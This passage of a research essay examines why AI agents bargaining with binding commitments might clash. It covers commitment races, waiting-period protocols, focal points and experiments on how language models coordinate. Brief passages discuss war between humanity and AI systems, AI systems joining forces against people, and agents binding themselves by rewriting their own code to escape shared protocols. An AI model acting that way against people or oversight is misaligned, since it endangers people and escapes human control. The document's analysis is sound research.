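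This is not enough if both agents know both rules and each hopes to impose the one that favours it. Each then has a reason to ignore what it learns about the other's demand, because responding would let the other dictate terms. DiGiovanni points out that this returns them to a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves. If each starts out thinking the other is only 5 per cent likely to dare, both dare, and they keep going even when each can see that the other isn't swerving.

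An agent that did respond to what it saw would swerve and lose 1 instead of 10. But an opponent who knew this would dare every time. Agents can compromise by responding to some kinds of information and ignoring others, but they must choose which kinds before they know what the information will reveal. Agents with different starting beliefs may well choose differently.

DiGiovanni also doubts that agents could easily be updateless when it mattered. They would have to set aside what they knew, work out which choice would have looked best without that knowledge, and convince their opponents that they would make that choice. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats deciding to become updateless as a commitment, so agents could race to make it. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and later wrote that he was glad he had been unable to bind himself.

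### Could a superintelligence take its time?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents don't have to hurry to commit. The post is mainly about artificial superintelligences (ASIs) in distant parts of the universe that learn about each other by running simulations. According to the post, such an agent faces only two deadlines. It must commit before it simulates the other agent and reads the other's commitment, and before its own reasoning has used so much computing power that the other can no longer simulate it. Neither deadline is urgent, because an agent can think for as long as it likes, commit, and only then look at its opponent.

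Two agents that do this may still choose incompatible demands, so the post adds a graduated punishment. Suppose each agent starts with 50 per cent of a pie and commits to taking 51 per cent. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49 per cent, plus half a per cent of the pie for every per cent its own share is below 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, so slightly incompatible demands destroy only 6 per cent of the pie. The extra penalty is meant to deter greedy demands. Without it, an agent could demand 70 per cent in the hope of meeting someone who asked for only 30, and would still keep 49 per cent if it was wrong.

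The losses grow quickly as the demands rise. By the same rule, two agents that each demanded 60 per cent, as in the Center's example, would end up with 20 per cent each. The author expects superintelligences to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid overlaps this large, but that expectation assumes they would agree about what to demand.

Within days, the author had become less confident, and on 13 April put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent. The solution required agents to think about what to demand without accidentally imagining their opponents accurately enough for the opponents to influence them.

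By 16 April the author had found a potentially fatal flaw. The plan relies on agents refusing to yield to an opponent that has blindly bound itself to an extreme demand. But an agent could make an exception for opponents that bound themselves before they could have known about the exception. This would avoid a damaging fight and apparently wouldn't encourage anyone to become like them. If agents do this, binding oneself blindly is a winning strategy after all, and the race may start again. A reader suggested that refusing to yield would still discourage whoever had decided to create such an opponent. The author thought this might be right but was less certain than before that commitment races end fairly. The proposal now offered only the hope that graduated punishment would keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

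Even a complete solution might come too late. When a commenter asked why people couldn't leave these problems to future AI systems, DiGiovanni replied that early systems might be no better at them than human specialists, and that people might lock bad decisions about commitments into those systems. In the Center's example, the successor would still have to demand 60 per cent even if it were far wiser than the system that created it.

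### A delay before commitments bind

The boomerang protocol would give agents time to discover a clash before their commitments become final. Agents register their commitments with a shared authority, such as a blockchain network or an international body, which records their order. Each commitment binds only after a fixed waiting period. Before this period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, and reveals it afterwards. Only the agent that registered later can make its decision depend on what the earlier one decides.

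Suppose A registers a demand for 60 per cent at noon on Monday, and B registers the same demand an hour later, before learning of A's. Verification takes three days and the waiting period is a week. By Thursday both know that their demands clash. B can submit a decision to withdraw if A keeps its demand. A keeps it, so B withdraws, leaving A with 60 per cent and B with 40. The waiting period has to be longer than verification takes, so that B learns of the clash in time to withdraw.

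Sealing the decisions prevents a second race. If A could prove on Tuesday that it was going to keep its demand, both agents would hurry to give such proof first. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. An agent might get around this by announcing its decision and paying a trusted go-between to seal and submit it.

B can also keep its demand whatever A does, hoping A will back down. This is less tempting than in ordinary Chicken, because both agents know who registered first and B has a safe alternative. Agents would still race to register, and the winner's demand could be hasty and lopsided. Further rules could let them negotiate improvements during the waiting period.

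The hardest problem is getting agents to use the protocol. An AI system that can bind itself by altering its own code can do so without anyone's permission and skip the waiting period. Other agents would have to penalise commitments made outside the protocol, and each would prefer to leave that to someone else. An agent that already had an advantage in making ruthless commitments would have the least reason to join, so the protocol would be easier to establish before anyone knew which agents would have that advantage.

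## Focal points and where they fail

Two parties that commit without seeing each other's demands can still avoid a clash if each correctly guesses what the other will claim. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that people are often good at this. He asked a few dozen people, most of them from New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had no plan and could not communicate. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

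Two people trying to meet in New York could have met anywhere, provided both went to the same place. Grand Central worked because it stood out and each person could expect the other to notice this. An outcome that stands out in this way is called a focal point. What stands out depends on people's backgrounds. Grand Central stood out to people from New Haven because their trains arrive there, but people from elsewhere might have gone to the Empire State Building.

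Schelling thought that rivers, coastlines and old borders serve as focal points in disputes over land. If two armies halt at an arbitrary line across a plain, either can ask why the line should not be a mile further on. A river is a more obvious stopping place than anywhere else nearby, so each side can expect the other to stop there and to treat a crossing as a new attack.

### How an obvious division prevents a clash

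Suppose a river crosses the territory that A and B dispute, with 0.65 of the land on A's side and 0.35 on B's. If A expects B to claim only the land on B's side, A gets 0.65 by doing the same, less by claiming less, and a war worth 0.50 by claiming more. If B expects A to claim 0.65, B gets 0.35 by claiming its own side and a war worth 0.25 by claiming more, so neither gains by binding itself to a larger claim.

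Even a moderately obvious border can hold, because neither side has to be certain that the other will insist on it. If A claims 0.70, it gains 0.05 if B accepts 0.30 and loses 0.15 if B holds to the river, so the claim is worth the risk only if A thinks B is more than 75 per cent likely to give way. If B claims 0.45, it stands to gain or lose 0.10, so it needs a better than even chance that A will settle for 0.55.

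This protection fails if one side can commit first and prove it, because the other side is then better off yielding, no matter where the river is. An obvious division also wouldn't help in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, because both players try for the whole prize anyway.

### When several divisions stand out

A two-player game is symmetric if, whenever one player can get payoff a and the other b, the reverse is also possible. Nash proved that every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy. Stastny and colleagues point out that this gives symmetric games natural focal points. If the players are dividing money, the obvious choice is an equal split.

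Symmetry is less helpful when the players cannot split the prize. In the symmetric concert game, each player gets 3 if they meet at their own favourite concert, 2 if they meet at the other's, and nothing if they miss each other. In the equilibrium that treats both alike, each chooses their own favourite with probability 0.6. They miss each other 52 per cent of the time and average only 1.2 each. They could average 2.5 each by following a fair coin that both can see, but only if each already expects the other to follow it.

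The territorial dispute is asymmetric, and several divisions stand out:

| Principle | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each side's chance of winning a war | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Equal shares of what peace saves | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| The river | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The simplest of these, equal halves, gives A only what it expects from war, so A has no reason to accept it. The others lie inside the bargaining range. If A insists on dividing the territory at the river and B insists on dividing it by the odds of winning, their claims add up to 1.05, and they fight over a twentieth of the territory.

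Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) state the general condition for coordinating on a focal point in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. In their model, each player scores every equilibrium by how much it stands out. Players who use the same scores and the same tie-breaking rule pick the same equilibrium. If one equilibrium stands out most to player 1 and another to player 2, the game has no unique focal point. Players whose scores differ can still coordinate if they happen to agree on which single equilibrium stands out most.

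### Experiments with people

People coordinate well when they don't care which option they coordinate on. In 2010 Bardsley and colleagues gave lists of options to about 50 people in Amsterdam and about 50 in Nottingham. Some questions asked them simply to pick an option, and others asked them to choose the same one as an unknown partner. Aharon and colleagues summarise the results with an index on which random choice scores about 1. In Nottingham the score rose from 1.20 when people simply picked to 2.18 when they tried to match, and in Amsterdam it rose from 1.12 to 1.85. One question offered five times of the week. The Nottingham participants' answers varied widely when they simply picked, but most chose Saturday night when they had to match.

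Schelling also tried a version with conflicting interests. Two players chose heads or tails. If both chose heads, A got $3 and B got $2, and if both chose tails, the amounts were reversed. Sixteen of 22 A players chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B players. Random pairs of these players would have matched about 58 per cent of the time. Heads seems to have been obvious enough that most B players chose it even though matching on heads gave them a dollar less than matching on tails.

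Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found a much weaker effect. Their players chose between X and Y and earned money only if they matched. X is the more conspicuous label. The table gives player 1's payoff first:

| If both choose X | If both choose Y | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Chance that a random pair matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
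| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs pushed coordination below the 50 per cent expected if each player tossed a coin. A game using Chicago skyscrapers gave a similar result. When matching on either building paid each player $100, 90 per cent chose the Sears Tower over the AT&T Building, so random pairs would match 82 per cent of the time. When one player at each building got an extra dollar, the expected match rate fell to 52 per cent.

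How the players failed to coordinate changed with the stakes. When the two outcomes differed by only ten cents, most players chose the one that favoured their partner, so pairs failed to match because both players deferred. With a dollar or more at stake, most chose the outcome that favoured themselves. Only the second pattern resembles conflicting demands. Crawford and colleagues suggest that the players may have started from a hunch about their partner and reasoned only a step or two beyond it.

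Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) were more optimistic in *Focal Points in Tacit Bargaining Problems*. Each pair of players saw a table with two squares, one for each player, and discs worth money scattered between the squares. Without communicating, each player claimed some of the discs. If no claims overlapped, they kept what they had claimed, and otherwise both got nothing. Players tended to claim the discs nearest their own square, which helped them avoid overlaps even when it left one player with less money than the other.

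The two experiments used different kinds of cue, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The label X marks an outcome without suggesting who should benefit from it, so a small difference in pay can easily stand out more. Closeness suggests who should get each disc, much as a river suggests who should get each bank. If this is right, borders and existing possession should help parties coordinate despite conflicts of interest better than mere prominence does. Schelling's result with heads and tails doesn't fit this neatly, but his samples were small and his questions informal.

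Even closeness is an imperfect focal point. Aharon and colleagues reanalysed data from 93 students who had played a related game in which each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. The pair earn a disc's value if they agree on who gets it, and each lose 20 per cent of its value if they don't. Pairs of students earned about 51 points between them across all the games. When a simple program that gave each disc to the nearest player replaced one of the students, the total rose to 66 or 76, depending on which student it replaced. The students had evidently fought over discs that the nearest-player rule would have settled.

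### When both sides appeal to fairness

Equality is a strong focal point in bargaining over money. *Information Bargaining* (2025) cites a large study by Lin and colleagues, who found that people accept equal splits more often and more quickly than slightly unequal ones. But the parties also have to agree on what they are making equal.

Roth and Murnighan (1982) tested this in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*. Two players bargained over how to divide 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize. The prize was $20 for one player and $5 for the other, and neither could win anything if they failed to agree. The two obvious divisions are 50 tickets each, or 20 for the $20 player and 80 for the $5 player, which gives both average winnings of $4. Under both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, each player gets 50 tickets, whatever the prizes are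 worth.

When the $5 player did not know the size of the other prize, agreements clustered around 50 tickets each. When the $5 player knew both prizes, many agreements moved towards 80 tickets for that player and 20 for the other. Knowing both prizes gave the $5 player a second respectable principle to appeal to, equal expected winnings, which favoured that player more than equal tickets did. Deadlock was most common when the $5 player knew both prizes but it was not common knowledge who knew what, so the $20 player could not tell whether a demand for most of the tickets was a sincere appeal to fairness or a bluff. Nydegger and Owen's students, who knew what each other's poker chips were worth, had all equalised the money.

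People can also disagree about fairness when they have the same information. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein 1997) describes experiments in which pairs of students negotiated a settlement to a real Texas lawsuit by an injured motorcyclist claiming $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both read the same testimony, guessed what a judge had awarded, and then bargained while legal costs reduced their earnings. They could earn a bonus for an accurate guess, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

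When the students knew their roles before reading the testimony, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $18,600 more than the defendants', and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading it, the difference was about $6,900, and 6 per cent failed to settle. Knowing which side they were on seems to have changed how they read the evidence. In a related experiment, asking students to list the weaknesses of their own case reduced failures from 35 per cent to 4 per cent.

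This result is more worrying for A and B than Crawford's ten cents. The students chose their principles sincerely, and many of them presumably thought they were asking for the focal settlement. If A sincerely believes the river is the obvious place to settle and B believes the obvious settlement follows the odds of winning, each can bind itself to its demand believing that the other sees the same settlement.

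### Would people and AI systems find the same things obvious?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein names missing focal points as one of three main dangers in a conflict between humanity and AI. He is concerned with how far a war would escalate. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side shows restraint, it gets 0 and its opponent gets 0.3. Limited war and total war are both equilibria, so each side will hold back only if it expects the other to.

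States have settled on such limits in the past, such as sparing cities, not using gas or nuclear weapons, and confining a war to one region. Schelling thought that these limits hold better when each side can answer a breach in kind. Goldstein argues that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory to spare in return. Their data centres may be inside human cities, biological weapons would not harm AI systems, and the two sides would have no earlier wars as precedents. He suggests creating the missing symmetry, for example by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list of equivalent targets that matches each human city to a cluster of computers.

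The choice between limited and total war is a stag hunt, which is an easier problem than choosing a division. Goldstein does not apply the argument to clashing demands, but the same gap would probably appear there. For instance, an equal share per individual is hardly an obvious division if one side can copy itself.

The best direct evidence on people and AI systems comes from Aharon and colleagues, who gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models. When they pooled people's choices with those of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, the matching score was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 on the Nottingham questions. Offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many people chose 2000, while models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Asked to match on a prize, people overwhelmingly chose money, while models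 most often chose chocolate. When told to choose the most distinctive option, the models favoured "win nothing".

Telling the models to choose as a person from Nottingham would raised their scores, generally above the human level. This shows that they know a good deal about what people find obvious, even if they don't use it unprompted. But the instruction did not help on every question. With heavy reasoning, GPT-oss-120B sometimes chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league, which is a more local answer than an ordinary resident would give.

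The models did better when the cue was closeness. In the disc game, GPT-oss-120B behaved much like the program that gives each disc to the nearest player. When it was paired with the students' recorded choices, the pair scored about 61 points in total, compared with 51 for two students. Instructing it to maximise its own payoff made little difference; its average fell from 28.5 to 27.3.

### Copies of one model

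A copy of itself seems an ideal partner for a model, since the model can predict the copy's choice from its own. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 models in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* They told each model that its counterpart was the same model, had the two play a single round without communicating, and rotated the order of the options so that a habit of choosing the first would not look like coordination. On their scale, 1 is the best joint result, 0 is the worst equilibrium that treats the players alike, and −1 is the worst possible result.

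Copies did well in games where they only had to make the same choice and both wanted the same outcome. But copies of several models did badly in the concert game, which economists traditionally call Battle of the Sexes. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash coordinated well in nearly every type of game, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in Battle of the Sexes and two other games. The small open model Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. With payoffs of 3 and 2, that score would mean its copies chose the same concert only about 6 per cent of the time, far less often than by chance.

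Identical reasoning can cause this failure because the two copies prefer different concerts. If both insist on their favourite, or both give way, they go to different concerts. A copy can predict the other perfectly and still need a reason why one of them in particular should yield. A larger model was not reliably better at finding such a reason.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, ran the same kind of game for 50 rounds with two older Llama models from Meta and two older Qwen models from Alibaba. Player A preferred the opera and player B preferred football. When the models answered without reasoning first, copies of three of the four settled almost entirely on the opera, although player B was shown a higher payoff for football.

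### Models from different developers

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also paired different models in both seating orders, for 12 pairings in total. In 11 of them, the pair went mostly or entirely to the opera, including all eight that combined a Llama with a Qwen. The partial exception was a pairing of two Qwen models. By contrast, the reinforcement learners that Stastny and colleagues trained separately often settled on different concerts.

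The opera was both player A's favourite and the first option on the list, so the experiment doesn't show which cue the models followed. Both cues also depended on the experimenters, who gave the models the same two options in the same order and made one model player A and the other player B. Agents from rival companies, each with its own instructions, might not share a list. Aharon and colleagues saw models choose the first option because they expected another model to do the same, even though the order changed at random. They also found that models from the same family matched each other better than models from a mixture of families did. People in Nottingham clearly outperformed the mixed group of models when asked to match a partner.

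*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides the broadest comparison, testing 25 models from seven developers on 38 games with neutral labels in random order. The models' coordination rates ranged only from 62 to 85 per cent, compared with 1.5 to 71.5 per cent for cooperation in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the coordination figures combine several games, some of which involve no conflict over which outcome to coordinate on, and the paper does not compare pairs of the same model with pairs of different models in Battle of the Sexes.

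Affonso's results for Nash's demand game, with 100 tokens at stake, bear more directly on clashing demands. When the models played one another, their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the tokens, with no clear relation to how cooperative they were elsewhere. Half the tokens seems to have been a ceiling for models from every developer. This is encouraging, but the game is the easiest possible case because it is symmetric and the equal split is obvious.

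Settling on an obvious division can be wasteful when the parties' needs differ. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents negotiated over resources for projects with different requirements. In 12.5 per cent of rounds, both asked for the same quantity of a shared resource, and nearly half of those rounds ended with a worse joint result than they could have achieved. The agents avoided a clash but didn't find out what each of them needed.

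### Does more thought or talk help?

Reasoning can weaken a focal point by drawing attention to what each player stands to lose. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let their models reason step by step, player B began to press for football. For the smallest Llama model, the average distance from equilibrium rose from 0.03 to 0.39. The effect was smaller in two other models, and one Qwen model coordinated better. Aharon and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reliably help GPT-oss. Its longer deliberations often ended in an arbitrary choice, such as the first item on the list.

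The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than its length. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a method in which a model predicts its partner's move before choosing its own, which significantly improved coordination. The method helps only if the partner is predictable. If two models each predicted that the other would insist, both would give way and they would still fail to coordinate.

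Letting the models communicate does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), results in Battle of the Sexes varied widely with the model and the language of the instructions. In English and Arabic, agents running Meta's Llama 4 often did slightly better without communication, especially when they played only once. If changing the language can change how the same model behaves, two companies that deploy that model in different countries cannot assume that their agents will share a focal point.

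### The argument from shared training data

Most language models learn from largely similar text, so one might expect them to converge on the same focal points. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) supports this expectation. It compared answers to 100 open-ended requests and found that models from different developers often gave very similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes how much this shows. The original work compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to look different. Among pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32 per cent are still similar enough to pass the original threshold for convergence. But the original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some real similarity probably remains. The paper also found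 that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. A company's private instructions to its agent could therefore undo some of the similarity that comes from common training data.

The argument seems reasonable for problems like meeting in New York, where any shared habit will do, but it is weaker for bargaining. Models trained on the same books will have learned the same rival principles of fairness, and an agent working for A may sincerely favour the one that suits A, as the students playing plaintiffs did. Similarity could also make it easier for AI systems to join forces against people, so Goldstein suggests building systems that think in very different ways. The same differences would make it harder for two such systems to settle a dispute.

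Shared habits would also give an advantage to whoever presents the options. If models tend to settle on the first deal listed, each developer will want its preferred deal at the top, and the two sides may make incompatible demands about the order of the list.

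## Why full information does not remove the problem

Even if A and B showed each other their accounts, armies and war plans, they might still not know what the other was about to demand. Full information covers each side's payoffs, strength and options, but not which option it will choose. This strategic uncertainty can cause a harmful clash on its own.

In the game of Chicken, a driver's better choice depends on how likely they think the other is to swerve. Let s be that probability. Daring gains 1 if the other swerves and loses 10 otherwise, so on average it is worth s − 10(1 − s), or 11s − 10. Swerving loses 1 if the other dares and nothing otherwise, so on average it is worth s − 1. Daring is better whenever s is above 0.9. If each driver thinks the other is 95 per cent likely to swerve, each expects 0.45 from daring and −0.05 from swerving. Both dare, and both lose 10, although neither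 was wrong about any payoff.

Experiments with people also suggest that this kind of uncertainty makes bargaining less efficient. In *The role of strategic uncertainty in games*, pairs played Nash's demand game, and one player in each pair could opt out. Some pairs could chat first, and others could also sign binding contracts. Results were more efficient with chat than without it, and most efficient with contracts. Players opted out less often and were less likely to demand too little. The underlying game was the same, so the improvement came from what players could learn or settle about each other's behaviour.

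### A good equilibrium may exist without anyone reaching it

In their 2022 series on conflict between AI systems, Clifton and colleagues distinguished whether rational agents have an efficient equilibrium available from whether they will play it. A Prisoner's Dilemma has no efficient equilibrium, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

Conditional commitments, which depend on what the other party has committed to, can make cooperation an equilibrium. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a simple scheme that Tennenholtz published in 2004. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code, and both programs cooperate if the other is identical and defect otherwise. A player who submitted a different program would face defection, so neither gains by switching and both cooperate.

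*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proved a much more general result for two-player games. With suitable conditional commitments, the players can reach in equilibrium any feasible outcome that gives each at least what that player could guarantee alone. The paper's commitment devices also avoid the circular case in which each player's promise depends on the other's and neither ever takes effect.

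Some of these outcomes require shared randomness, such as the coin toss that both concert-goers can see.

In the territorial dispute, this theorem implies that A and B could again settle on any division in the bargaining range. Suppose each adopts the commitment "A gets 0.70 if the other side has made this same commitment, and otherwise there is war". B gets 0.30 by adopting it and 0.25 by refusing, so it adopts. But a commitment that gives A 0.55 would also keep the peace if both sides adopted it. If A adopts the 0.70 version and B adopts the 0.55 version, their commitments don't match, and they go to war.

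Better programs can cooperate despite some differences in their code. Oesterheld proposed one in 2019 that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise does whatever its counterpart would do against it. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulation cooperates unconditionally. With a probability of 1 per cent, this takes about a hundred steps on average. The two programs can therefore cooperate even if different companies wrote them.

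In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, there is only one way to cooperate, whereas A and B would first have to agree on which split of the territory counts as cooperating.

### Adding private information

The theorem of Kalai and colleagues applies when the players have no private information. Economists have shown that, under many conditions, players who start with private information will remove it by proving the facts to each other. The strongest type reveals its strength, which makes everyone who stays silent look weaker, so the next strongest type has a reason to reveal its strength too.

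DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example where this fails. Country 1 proposes a division of some territory, and country 2 either accepts or fights. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a vulnerable site in one of two places. Country 1 would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but lose more from attacking the wrong one, so it doesn't risk a guess.

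Country 2 could let inspectors in to prove that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover the vulnerable site. A strong country 2 therefore keeps them out. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a demand that only a weak country 2 would accept, and a strong country 2 fights.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional as well. Country 2 commits to admitting the inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself to an agreed division and to leaving the vulnerable site alone. A country that tries to break the arrangement gets no information and faces punishment. They proved that devices like these allow every efficient outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as under punishment to occur in equilibrium, even when the players start with private information.

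This requires extensive mutual transparency, and an AI system that shows its code to prove its commitments might also reveal its secrets. One proposal would put copies of the two systems in a sealed environment where they can inspect each other completely. The copies would report only what the commitment devices would do, and the environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything else. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had these abilities, and they presented the scheme as an ideal to work towards.

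They also acknowledged that it does not settle which agreement to choose. Their theorem shows that, for a given target outcome, players who have all adopted devices for it have no reason to change. If several outcomes are efficient and arguably fair, developers will still have to coordinate on one or build systems that can accept more than one.

### Is the list of causes complete?

Clifton and colleagues claim that their six causes cover every way rational agents can end up with an inefficient outcome. They argue by elimination, relying mainly on these theorems.

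Suppose first that a game has no efficient equilibrium. The agents must then lack at least one of conditional commitments, shared randomness and conditional disclosure, because all three together would create such an equilibrium. Conflict in this case therefore has at least one of three causes: inability to commit, indivisible stakes without a usable lottery, or private information that someone cannot or will not disclose.

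Suppose the game has an efficient equilibrium, but the outcome is still inefficient. Either the agents are all playing the same inefficient equilibrium, or they are not playing any single equilibrium and at least one has misjudged what another will do. Clifton and colleagues list two causes of the second kind. One is miscoordination, which includes incompatible commitments. The other is the fear that the other side punishes cooperators, as when A doesn't offer a conditional peace because it wrongly believes that B attacks anyone who offers one.

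This fear and coordination on a bad equilibrium are the two causes they consider unlikely, but the argument has to include both because rationality alone does not rule them out.

In their research poster *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, DiGiovanni and Clifton call this the first exhaustive classification of its kind. They divide miscoordination into pure coordination failures, where both sides want the same outcome, and bargaining problems, where they want different ones. The first could happen to Schelling's strangers trying to find each other in New York, and the second to drivers in a game of Chicken.

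The elimination argument seems sound in outline, but a list of causes is easy to make complete if one category is broad enough. The poster defines miscoordination as a mismatch between agents who are each trying to play the same equilibrium as the other. But in some games, a rational player with mistaken expectations can choose a strategy that belongs to no equilibrium. The list covers these cases only if miscoordination means any harmful wrong guess about another player. A complete list of possible causes also does not show how common each one is.

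### War between states that predict each other correctly

Fully informed states can fight even when neither is wrong about the other, unlike the two confident drivers who crash. In *The Power to Hurt*, Slantchev built a model that seems designed to prevent war. Two states take turns proposing how to divide a flow of benefits, and after each rejected offer they can fight or stay at peace. Fighting brings no gains, and both states prefer peace and know all the payoffs.

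Even so, the model has equilibria in which the states fight for years before settling, because each expects a worse deal if it stops early. For example, the states could split the benefits equally from the start, but a state that stopped fighting early would have to accept a share of 0.3 permanently. If each state values a year's benefits at 0.9 times those of the year before, four years of fighting for nothing followed by an equal split are worth as much as a share of 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or about 0.33, every year from the start. This is more than 0.3, so both keep fighting, although both would have preferred to split the benefits equally at once.

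The threat of 0.3 works because it is also part of an equilibrium. Once a state stops fighting, both sides expect the bad settlement, and neither gains by resisting it alone. Slantchev's states know which agreement will follow each move, so the existence of many possible agreements contributes to the war in a different way from a clash of demands.

Slantchev's main example is the Vietnam War. Under President Johnson, neither side seriously tried to start negotiations, because each wanted military success first and thought that stopping early would give the other an advantage. This fits the model, but these expectations may depend on private information. Slantchev suggests that states might fear that an early peace offer would look like weakness, which matters only if the other side is unsure how strong they are. He also admits that the model's many equilibria make the theory hard to test.

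The stag hunt that Fearon discussed in 1995 has a simpler equilibrium of this kind, in which each state attacks because it correctly expects the other to attack.

### Delay without secrets

Strategic uncertainty can also cause delay when bargainers expect the delay and nobody makes a mistake. *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty* (Friedenberg 2019) studies bargainers who know all the payoffs and available moves. They are also strategically sophisticated, meaning that each is rational and continues to treat the other as rational for as long as the other's behaviour allows.

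Friedenberg limited the bargainers' uncertainty further. Each knows what the other will do until something unexpected happens in the negotiation. Even so, they may take a long time to agree.

The cause is what Friedenberg calls second-order optimism. Suppose A could offer B 0.40 of a prize today, and B, expecting nothing better, would accept it. A might still worry that such a generous first offer would make B more optimistic, leading B to think A would give even more and to hold out for 0.50. A therefore starts with a poor offer and saves the good one for later. Both lose something from the delay, but A is right about B's payoffs and, if the negotiation goes to plan, about how it will end.

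In *Why negotiations fail* (2014), an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business, Friedenberg explained that a person "may get stuck with a set of beliefs" about the other party. The article gives strikes and government shutdowns as examples of the resulting losses.

Such delays depend on which beliefs the bargainers consider possible. In a supplement, Friedenberg (2019) examined a three-round version in which player 1 makes the first and third offers. Suppose the prize loses a tenth of its value each round. In the last round, player 1 could take everything, which is worth 0.9 of the prize one round earlier. Player 2 can therefore keep only 0.1 in the second round, and that is worth 0.09 at the start. The standard prediction is that player 1 immediately offers 0.09 and player 2 accepts.

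Friedenberg showed that sophisticated players reach the same result if the model allows a wide enough range of beliefs. Delay in this short game requires something that narrows the range, perhaps a shared history or a common understanding of how such talks usually go. Friedenberg's mechanism is therefore more specific than the claim that uncertainty about behaviour causes delay.

Another difference is that the parties in this model lose time but remain free to agree, whereas A and B are no longer free to agree once they have made incompatible binding demands. Strategic uncertainty is more dangerous when the parties can commit themselves before it is resolved.

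### Is this private information under another name?

A sceptic might say that incompatible commitments are a form of private information, because B's strategy is just one more thing A doesn't know about B. This is true in a formal language that game theorists use. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger 1995) assigns each player a type, which specifies the player's payoffs, beliefs about others, and action. If A doesn't know B's type, A may be unsure about any of these.

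A model with player types can separate uncertainty about payoffs from uncertainty about behaviour. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, all of a player's possible types have the same payoffs but differ in their beliefs and actions. Everyone therefore knows what game they are playing but remains uncertain about how the others will act. Fearon's category of private information can be widened to include this uncertainty, but it then no longer explains why proving one's strength or costs would fail to prevent the clash.

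The incentives also differ. In Fearon's account, B may want to hide how much it would lose in a war, because A would use that knowledge to demand more. In the game of Chicken, a driver who has firmly decided to dare usually wants the other driver to know. The other driver may prefer not to find out, because a driver known to watch and then give way invites others to dare.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes agents that can open or close the channels through which they would learn about each other's commitments before they bargain. In the model, the agents have no private information in Fearon's sense and make only fully credible commitments. One agent might close a channel to show that the other could not influence it by making a high demand early. If the other does the same, they may lock in incompatible demands, such as 50 per cent for one and 70 per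 cent for the other.

In this case the agents have chosen to be ignorant. DiGiovanni does not assume that they have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments or play an equilibrium. The model therefore shows that a clash is possible without private information, but it does not predict how often one would happen.

Experience should also affect the two kinds of uncertainty differently. A union and an employer that have negotiated for decades have probably seen each other make concessions and learned what the other values. Friedenberg argues that private information is then a poor explanation for a new breakdown. A party that doubts the other can concede has to believe that the other has lost that ability. Fearon (2004) and Powell (2006) made similar arguments about wars.

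Over a long relationship, each side also learns how the other tends to bargain, but past behaviour is a weaker guide to a strategy than to a stable preference. A party can change its strategy whenever it expects that the other has changed its own, and much higher stakes may give both sides reason to do so. Two AI systems that had settled thousands of small disputes might still misjudge each other in their first large one.

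### Is it a commitment problem?

A better argument for keeping Fearon's list starts from the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, which implies that suitable conditional commitments would have prevented the war between A and B. Perhaps the war's real cause was that A and B could not make those commitments.

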